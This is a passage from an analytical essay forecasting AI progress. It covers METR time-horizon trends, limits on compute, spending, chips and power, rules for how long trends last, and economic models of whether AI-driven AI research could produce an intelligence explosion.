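The two-year gap between the first and last dates in the table comes from a disagreement about what happened in 2024, when horizons went from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold. Fox attributes this to reasoning models such as o1, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and developers reward those that succeed. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training uses a large share of the compute budget. The 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 suggests that growth had not slowed by then.

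Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another measure, which tested models without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to rule one out. Progress may therefore be fast on work that a computer can check and slower elsewhere.

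METR's November results support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model with a time horizon of a working week on software tasks can therefore still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth that much time.

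The fast rate may also include some feedback from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that about 80% of the company's recent acceleration came from using AI in its own research. Older data therefore deserves more weight in estimating what the trend would reach without help from AI. At the slowest rate in the table, the trend still reaches a work-year by the end of 2029.

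### The argument from research effort

Even if we could confidently predict when AI will complete year-long software tasks, we still wouldn't know what would happen next. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by comparing how fast AI research effort and human research effort grow. Their argument is the best available case that existing trends are enough for AI to transform the world within a few years, and Adelstein relies on it heavily.

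MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the number of AI systems that companies can run. Running costs fall tenfold a year and the amount of hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold, so companies can run 25 times as many copies of the same kind of system each year. They conclude that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, and they expect this to stay true even after AI overtakes people. Suppose that AI now contributes a thousandth as much research effort as humans do. Even if its growth stayed at 25-fold a year, AI would catch up in a little over two years, and two years after that it would contribute hundreds of times as much as humans.

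They add that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Whether that holds depends on how the slowdown is defined. Twenty-five-fold annual growth is a rise of 2,400% a year. A hundredth of that is 24%, still several times the growth of human effort, which their ratio implies is below 5%. But if each doubling instead takes 100 times as long, the doubling time goes from 2.6 months to more than 21 years. AI effort would then grow by 3.3% a year, which might be slower than human effort. After a tenfold slowdown, AI effort would still grow by at least 38% a year under either definition.

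The number of copies can grow without AI speeding up its own development, as long as companies keep buying hardware and finding cheaper ways to run models. But these copies may not count as researchers. A million copies of a system that cannot choose a worthwhile experiment cannot replace one scientist who can, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that this limitation is real. The comparison shows how quickly research effort would grow once AI could do a researcher's job, but not when that would happen.

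Whether the argument then needs recursive self-improvement depends on what the AI systems research. If they design medicines, materials and machines, technology could advance much faster while AI improved at its old pace. This version depends least on feedback, but it still requires AI to take over work that only people have done, which restores the old link between output and the number of researchers. If the AI systems research AI, they produce better AI researchers, which is self-improvement in the ordinary sense.

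Adelstein's essay depends more directly on self-improvement, although he presents his conclusion as what follows if trends continue. He begins with the trends in compute and efficiency, which people and money can sustain for now. He then extends METR's time horizon to tasks of weeks or months and infers that AI could replace many human researchers. This step doesn't depend on feedback, but it assumes that a system able to finish long tasks can also run a research programme. He answers the objection that AI is bad at choosing research directions by saying that AI able to do very long tasks could write extended reports on promising ones. His reply also relies on feedback, because he expects such AI to speed up software progress, which would help companies make it better at autonomous research.

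His last step is the explosion itself. He grants that ideas get harder to find, but twice as much AI capacity allows roughly twice as much automation of research, and he thinks this effect is larger. This claim is about the strength of a feedback loop rather than the extension of a measured trend, so it could be false even if compute, efficiency and time horizons all stayed on trend for another decade.

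Adelstein is also more cautious about dates than his headline odds suggest. He points out that AI research effort would multiply by 95 trillion if it grew 25-fold a year for ten years. A reader asked why someone who believed this would offer to bet only on a single year of 10% growth in American GDP. Adelstein answered that the 95 trillion figure illustrated rapid exponential growth and was not a prediction. He put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%.

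The economics writer Noah Smith makes a looser case for trends. In his introduction to Naam's essay against a runaway process, which he published on his blog, he says he is agnostic about the dispute and doubts that it matters much in practice. He argues that AI already outperforms people in many respects and will soon do so in most or all of them, so the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. This is plausible, but 2040 is well over a decade away, and he describes AI itself rather than how the world would change. Extrapolation can't make his forecast much more definite, because even the slowest trend in the table gives a time horizon in January 2040 of more than 400,000 working years for a single task, a number with no clear meaning.

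### What a higher score would mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, why they do not forecast in this way. They accept in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers could forecast its value, but they had to run the model to learn what level of chess skill came with it.

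Gregory Lewis (2026) gives a more technical version in *General capability*. Saying that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. We have such a scale for temperature but not for AI capability. A model that scores 20% on a test isn't necessarily twice as good at the work the test represents as a model that scores 10%. Lewis also points out that a score of zero doesn't usually mean complete inability, nor 100% complete mastery.

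METR's scale avoids part of this problem, since two hours is twice as long as one. But each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in ability. Going from one minute to two may mostly require making fewer mistakes, while going from one year to two may require new skills, such as noticing that the original plan was wrong. Beyond some point, longer horizons could also add nothing. Fox suggests that people can split almost any large project into pieces that take a year or less. If so, a system with a one-year horizon might already be able to do everything in its field.

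METR's tasks limit what a long horizon means outside software. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace workers on a large scale. His conclusion goes too far, since the same tests put GPT-4 far below GPT-5 and users would agree. But The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) is right that the graph does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

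Part of the gap between benchmark results and real work is already visible. In March 2025, METR noted that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. By October 2026, the best models had a benchmark horizon of about a working week, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

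None of this shows that a transformation is far off. If nobody knows what effects a given score will bring, they could be large, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that AI could become able to kill everyone at some unknown point along the trend line. Their objection applies to any confident date, early or late. It is weaker against forecasts of a few months, because a model with a slightly higher score will usually resemble the last one, and much stronger against forecasts that extend the trend through seven doublings and then predict effects on the whole economy.

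In reply to those who think software is too narrow to matter, Fox says that METR has also found exponential trends in mathematics, science, computer use and autonomous driving. His more important point is that much AI research consists of writing software, so a system that programmed better than the best people could help build its successor faster. On this view, the world does not have to change in proportion to the horizon, which only has to get long enough for AI to take over the work of improving AI.

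## How long AI trends can be expected to hold

If the AI time horizon keeps growing at its slowest measured rate for about three more years, it will reach projects that take a person a working year by the end of 2029. Every exponential trend bends eventually, because nothing physical can grow by a fixed percentage forever. Critics of AI forecasts often point out that such trends turn into sigmoids, S-shaped curves that look exponential at first, are steepest at the midpoint and then flatten toward a ceiling. Knowing this doesn't tell a forecaster whether the bend will come in 2027 or 2040.

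### The duration rule

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will slow is to understand what drives it. For example, we can forecast the peak of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Where nobody understands the process, he falls back on Lindy's law and expects a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates this with a passer-by who finds a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last was ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago, because the passer-by would have to have arrived in the last tiny fraction of the cycle.

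The rule assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total, then a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. It will last at least x more years if a/T is no more than a/(a + x), so:

chance of lasting at least x more years = a / (a + x)

The chance is one half when x equals a, so the median remaining life equals the trend's present age. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. These figures depend heavily on the start date, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists several breakthroughs that could equally well mark the start.

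| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts at least 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 76% |
| 2017, the transformer design behind language models | 9 years | 18% | 64% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% | 44% |
| 2024, models that reason step by step | 2 years | 50% | 29% |

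For time horizons, the last row fits Alexander's wording best. He counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend did so in 2024, when the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. Another limit of the rule is that it estimates when a trend will bend, but not in which direction. The 2024 change made the line steeper.

We are also probably not looking at AI trends at a random moment. Most people started watching them once AI had become impressive and expensive, and the expense could help end the trend. If people tend to notice booms late, the rule overestimates how much longer the boom will last.

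The rule fails badly when we know something about the causes. It would give an eighty-year-old even odds of living to 160. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives an example from AI. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annualised 8,400% for five and a half months, and would equal world output in early 2028 if that continued. The rule gives this trend about a one in five chance of lasting that long, but the real chance is practically zero. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* likewise argues that whether AI revenue growth levels off depends on the technology, and that no chart can settle the question. Alexander would mostly agree, since he offers the rule only as a default for people without a model of the causes.

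### How earlier extrapolations fared

METR's time horizon is a fair test of how long an AI trend holds, because METR published the trend before most of the growth happened. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table extends that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and whose horizon METR now puts at one hour.

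| Model | Seven-month line | Measured 50% horizon | Line too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 3 hours | 12 hours | about 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 3.5 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 6 hours | about 40 hours, by press report | 6 to 7 |

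After a year and a half, the trend line was too low by a factor of six or seven. It did not reach 40 hours until March 2028, about 19 months after Astra's release. The gap has widened with each new model, although in April 2026 Lee thought the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact. The paper had warned that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR suggested a doubling time of three to five months, based on only six data points. Doubling every four months would have predicted about 24 hours for September 2026, which is much closer.

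Forecasts of an early plateau did worse. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models then had time horizons of around an hour and a half to two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper came out. METR explains that such fits are fragile because the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

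Ge and colleagues did not claim a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their second model, which is more useful than their first, treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They prove that the product of a series of staggered sigmoids can look exponential until the last one flattens. Alexander describes the airspeed record similarly, with three or four technologies each reaching a limit before a better one took over, until nobody had enough reason to build the next. On this account, extrapolating the METR trend means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving soon enough to sustain it.

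Even well-informed forecasters have had to revise their forecasts toward faster progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she expected more than 100 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it will reach about 86 hours by the end of the year, well above her first forecast and slightly below her second. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that his group had switched to METR's revised set of tasks.

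Other forecasts were too high. According to Naam, a chart that accompanied *AI 2027* showed that by late 2026 AI would finish tasks that take people months. Such tasks are several times longer than the working week reported for Astra, and the gap is far larger in practice. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's real research work and nine minutes in Google's. Benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this difference comes from comparing AI with employees who already know the project.

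Modelling the causes of AI progress does not guarantee a better forecast either. Cotra's earlier *Biological Anchors* report correctly predicted that scaling up would drive progress, but its central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says no longer seems plausible. Causal knowledge is more reliable for the narrower question of how long the inputs to AI can keep growing at their present rate.

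### What fivefold growth requires

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but the total computing power available for AI has grown only about threefold, according to Wiblin. The largest training runs have grown faster than the total by using a larger share of it each year. That share has to rise by two-thirds every year, so a run that starts with a third of a company's computing power needs all of it after about two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which uses figures for mid-2025, estimates that developers could sustain fivefold growth this way for another one or two years. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the total.

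Growth in total compute depends first on money. Wiblin puts AI capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion. The price of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, so increasing compute fivefold each year would require spending to rise 3.5-fold each year, to $2.1 trillion in 2027 and over $7 trillion in 2028. Threefold annual growth would require $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.6 trillion in 2028 and $5.6 trillion in 2029. These figures may be too low, because prices have stopped falling. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

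Revenue might justify some of this spending. Wiblin estimates that the data centres built in 2026 must earn about $600 billion a year to repay investors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together will be earning at a rate of over $200 billion a year by the end of the year. But Epoch AI argues that investors will expand about tenfold, then wait to see the returns before expanding again, and that each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the wait. Buying chips takes about six months, building a data centre one to two years, and building a leading chip factory four to five. OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030 at its recent growth rate, or around 2035 with Epoch AI's allowance for lead times.

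Chips impose a firmer limit. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year, and a factory begun now will produce little before 2031. AI companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking production away from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of all chips and memory by 2030, after which compute can grow only through more machines and better chips. If better chips add about 40% a year, in line with past price declines, compute will grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a fivefold increase will take three years instead of one. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

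Electric power is a problem mainly because plants take so long to build. Colossus, which Epoch AI thought was the largest AI supercomputer at the time of writing, needed about 300 megawatts. The developer Crusoe planned to bring its Abilene site to 1,200 megawatts in 2026. If the power needed by the largest site doubled every year after that, it would reach almost 10,000 megawatts by 2029. Meta doesn't expect its Hyperion site, at more than 1,500 megawatts, until late 2029 or 2030. The largest American power plants, which mostly supply under 1,000 megawatts, have taken two to six years to build.

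These figures give rough dates at which each input would stop allowing fivefold growth.

| Input | Position in 2026 | Stops allowing fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One training run's share of a company's compute | already rising by about two-thirds a year | about 2027 |
| Spending | about $600 billion a year | 2027 or 2028 |
| Power at a single site | about 1,200 megawatts planned | 2027 or 2028 |
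| Chips diverted from other uses | still available, mostly gone by 2030 at threefold growth | about 2028 |

The dates could slip by a year or so. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years, and a government programme could shorten other delays. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the 12 months after October 2026, although Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

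### Ord's forecast of a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason: each new unit of compute produces less progress. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that developers no longer gain much from larger pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and now rely on reinforcement learning (RL). He thinks RL mostly helps by teaching models to make use of longer chains of reasoning. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds a cost every time someone uses the model.

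His main evidence comes from two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model think with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL training would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from longer thinking.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord explained why he expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and then tenfold again with budgets as large as GPT-4.5's. If RL compute grows tenfold a year, this room runs out around early 2028. He also thought METR's horizons might keep rising in the meantime, since METR's measure largely ignores cost. The fast growth in 2026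 therefore doesn't refute his forecast.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about five million, at about a third of the cost. At the fastest of these rates, a task that a new system can do only for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts and because better RL methods can more than double the improvement from extra compute.

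Falling AI prices help people who want last year's capability more than people trying to extend the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen remarkably fast, but that much recent progress was possible only with more expensive models. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis of the frontier, which found that as METR's tasks grew longer, the cost of having AI complete them stayed at around 3% of the cost of paying a person. Because of this result, he withdrew much of his January argument that AI was on course to cost more than human labour.

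Longer reasoning therefore looks affordable for several more years. But cheaper reasoning doesn't create more room to expand RL once RL takes up most of the training budget, so Ord's other point still stands.

### How far the inputs carry the trend

A slowdown in compute would affect more than the size of training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also need compute. If both kinds of compute grow at a steady rate, the result is simple:

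growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. The horizon rose with compute nearly as they predicted, though it levelled off a little for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows in about 2028, and found that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They started from the seven-month doubling time, so both dates now look late. At four months per doubling, the horizon goes from 40 hours to a working month by about May 2027, before any of these limits has had much effect. The horizon has also grown faster since 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth, which shows that c is not constant. Their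 model also assumes that a shortage of researchers never limits progress, so it leaves out any help from AI researchers.

The inputs alone therefore support extrapolating the present rate for one to two more years, to between late 2027 and the end of 2028, followed by growth at perhaps a third of that rate. If the slowdown comes at the start of 2028, when the horizon has reached 640 hours, and the doubling time goes from four months to twelve, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about August 2029. That is a year later than without the slowdown. The delay is greater for longer tasks. The horizon would reach ten working years at the end of 2032 instead of autumn 2029, and reaching it sooner would require a source of progress other than more compute.

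## How AI research done by AI could speed itself up

If compute can sustain the present pace of AI progress only until about 2028, faster progress after that has to come mainly from better software. AI systems that do AI research might develop that software, and since it would also make them better researchers, the process could speed itself up. Whether this happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

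### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good also assumed this process would repeat, with the first machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and each being better at designing machines than the one before.

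Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good said, the result may not be an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with an ability of 150, which designs one of 175, which designs one of 187.5. If the gains keep halving, no machine ever reaches 200. To rule this out, Good needed another premise, that each improvement is no harder to find than the last. A weaker premise would also be enough, that the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

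In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise of this kind, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that their design abilities differed only a little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right. The argument needs evidence about how difficulty rises over a long series of discoveries, and economists have a model for that.

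### A model of the loop

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable system. Let R be research effort. The standard model, which researchers adapted from Charles Jones's equation for technology, is:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much having more researchers working at once speeds up progress. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient.

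As in Jones's account, growth slows down if the number of human researchers is fixed. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Kremer's population model has the same structure, with people in place of copies of an AI system. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with a threshold of one. The ratio also tells us how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β.)

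Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each time S doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7. The growth rate then falls each time S doubles, and the next doubling takes about 11% more time than the last.

The table shows how long software efficiency would take to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold gain. Growth starts from the recent pace of threefold a year, at which the first doubling takes about seven and a half months. The last column assumes that switching to AI researchers immediately multiplies research effort by ten, which multiplies the initial growth rate by 10^λ.

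| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings from the recent pace | Ten doublings after a tenfold jump in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% longer | 10.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 6.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4.7 years | 1.2 years |

The initial jump in research effort matters as much as r. A loop that slows down but starts with ten times today's effort takes 4.7 years, the same as a loop that speeds up from today's effort. Software could therefore improve very quickly for a few years even if r were below one. An r slightly above one produces only a gentle acceleration by itself.

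Because S measures efficiency, the model is also limited to describing a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, but nobody has yet modelled that process properly.

### Estimating the returns to research

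We can estimate r from the past if software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily. For the growth rate of S to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in S^(−β). That requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of S, so:

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues make this calculation largely with data from Epoch AI. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training also triples each year, so r equals one, which is the threshold.

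Other estimates of efficiency growth give values of r well above or below one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found much slower progress for small models than for large ones. Estimates that cover all of training, including the stages after pre-training, tend to be higher. The table divides the logarithm of each growth estimate by the logarithm of the same threefold growth in research effort, because both quantities compound.

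| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Source | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times, small models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times, largest models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.8 |
| 3 times, pre-training | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times, all of training | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.1 |
| 10 times, all of training | Epoch AI, 2026 | 2.1 |

The last figure is probably too high, because it combines a recent estimate of progress with growth in research effort from an earlier period. Companies have since begun to use large numbers of AI coding agents in research, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

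Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the most prominent case for an r above one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They conclude from the evidence on past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Davidson had put the chance of accelerating growth from software alone at about 65%, but he expected r to fall as researchers used up the easier improvements. His best guess was that the acceleration would end after efficiency had risen by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At threefold a year, that gain takes four to six years, so he was describing several years of software progress compressed into less time.

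A problem with all these estimates is that researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from whatever improvement in AI added compute does not explain. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of the best algorithms help only when developers also have large amounts of training compute. If so, an r measured while training compute grew fivefold a year is too high for a world in which AI researchers have a fixed stock of chips.

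Cunningham and colleagues consider the more optimistic explanation that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would search for different algorithms and might find them. We can't determine from the historical data which explanation is right, because compute never stopped growing.

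### Experiments and the tasks that remain

The basic model assumes that twice as many AI researchers means twice as much research effort. But AI research also needs experiments, which require computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on the final training of its models, and the other 90% on experiments and similar work. If the chips are already busy, adding researchers may only lengthen the wait to run experiments.

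According to another Epoch AI estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, it spends on each input roughly in proportion to what that input contributes, so 1% more researchers should add about a third of 1% to research effort. If AI multiplies the researchers while compute for experiments stays fixed, R rises only as S^(1/3). The growth rate of S then varies as S^(λ/3 − β). By this rough calculation, growth speeds up only if r is greater than three, which is higher than any of the estimates in the last table.

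Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If doubling software efficiency halves the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Research effort then rises in proportion to S again, and the threshold returns to one.

The disagreement is therefore about how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea by training a small model to a fixed level of ability, better software reduces the compute each test needs. But if they have to test it at nearly the full scale of the newest model, each test needs just as many chips even as software becomes more efficient. Researchers may also save compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham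 and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Tasks that AI cannot do are another bottleneck. Suppose that a research advance takes 100 hours of work and AI can take over 90 of those hours. If AI does its part ten times faster, the advance takes 19 hours. If AI is 100 times faster, it takes 10.9 hours. Even if AI does its part instantly, the other ten hours remain, so research can go at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single component that is hard to speed up can hold back the whole process.

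The tenfold limit assumes that people can move from the automated tasks to the ones that remain. If only the most experienced researchers can do the remaining work, the gain will be smaller. Davidson's 2023 model assumes that people switch tasks without delay.

But the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. Research can go at most 1.25 times as fast when 20% of the work is automated, ten times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%, so most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks. In Davidson's model, the median time between AI that could readily automate 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them is 2.9 years. His 80% range is 0.8 to 12.5 years, so this part of the forecast alone can determine whether the change is sudden or slow.

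The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI improves. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before. Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. For example, code that uses half a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with problems where it can easily check its answers, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. A year of rapid improvements found by AI would therefore be weak evidence of lasting acceleration unless the improvements came from many parts of AI research.

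### How long one round takes

Developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute to further research. The standard model leaves out this delay, treating progress as continuous and each improvement as immediately making research more productive. Ord calls the time needed for one full cycle of improvement the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in finite time.

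If every round takes at least a month, at most 60 rounds fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total after five years is still finite. Growth can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, which requires the rounds to shrink toward zero quickly enough. If rounds last one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit within two years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total length has no limit, so growth is still finite at any given date.

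Growth can still be much faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord describes a system that adds the square of its capability in each round. In the continuous model, this produces a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. With rounds of fixed length, the number of digits in the capability score roughly doubles each round, but the score stays finite. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces superexponential growth without infinity, which the economists' equation does not allow.

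An example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect of a minimum generation time. In 1985 Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if making a new chip takes at least three months, however fast the AIs think, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed then rises 16-fold a year.

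Ord thinks progress in an intelligence explosion would probably begin at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain, then speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would settle into much faster exponential growth, then flatten out as capability neared some limit. That limit might come from the laws of physics, or much sooner from a lack of training data or the limitations of neural networks.

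The minimum generation time varies greatly with the kind of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds. A better pre-training method takes months, and a successor to today's best chip-printing machines could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

Ord's theorem does not rule out a transformation within a few years, because that wouldn't require infinite growth. He notes that if AI made research a steady ten times faster, companies would make a decade's progress every year, but the shape of the curve wouldn't change. A forecast of the next few years depends on how short the rounds become and how much each one adds.

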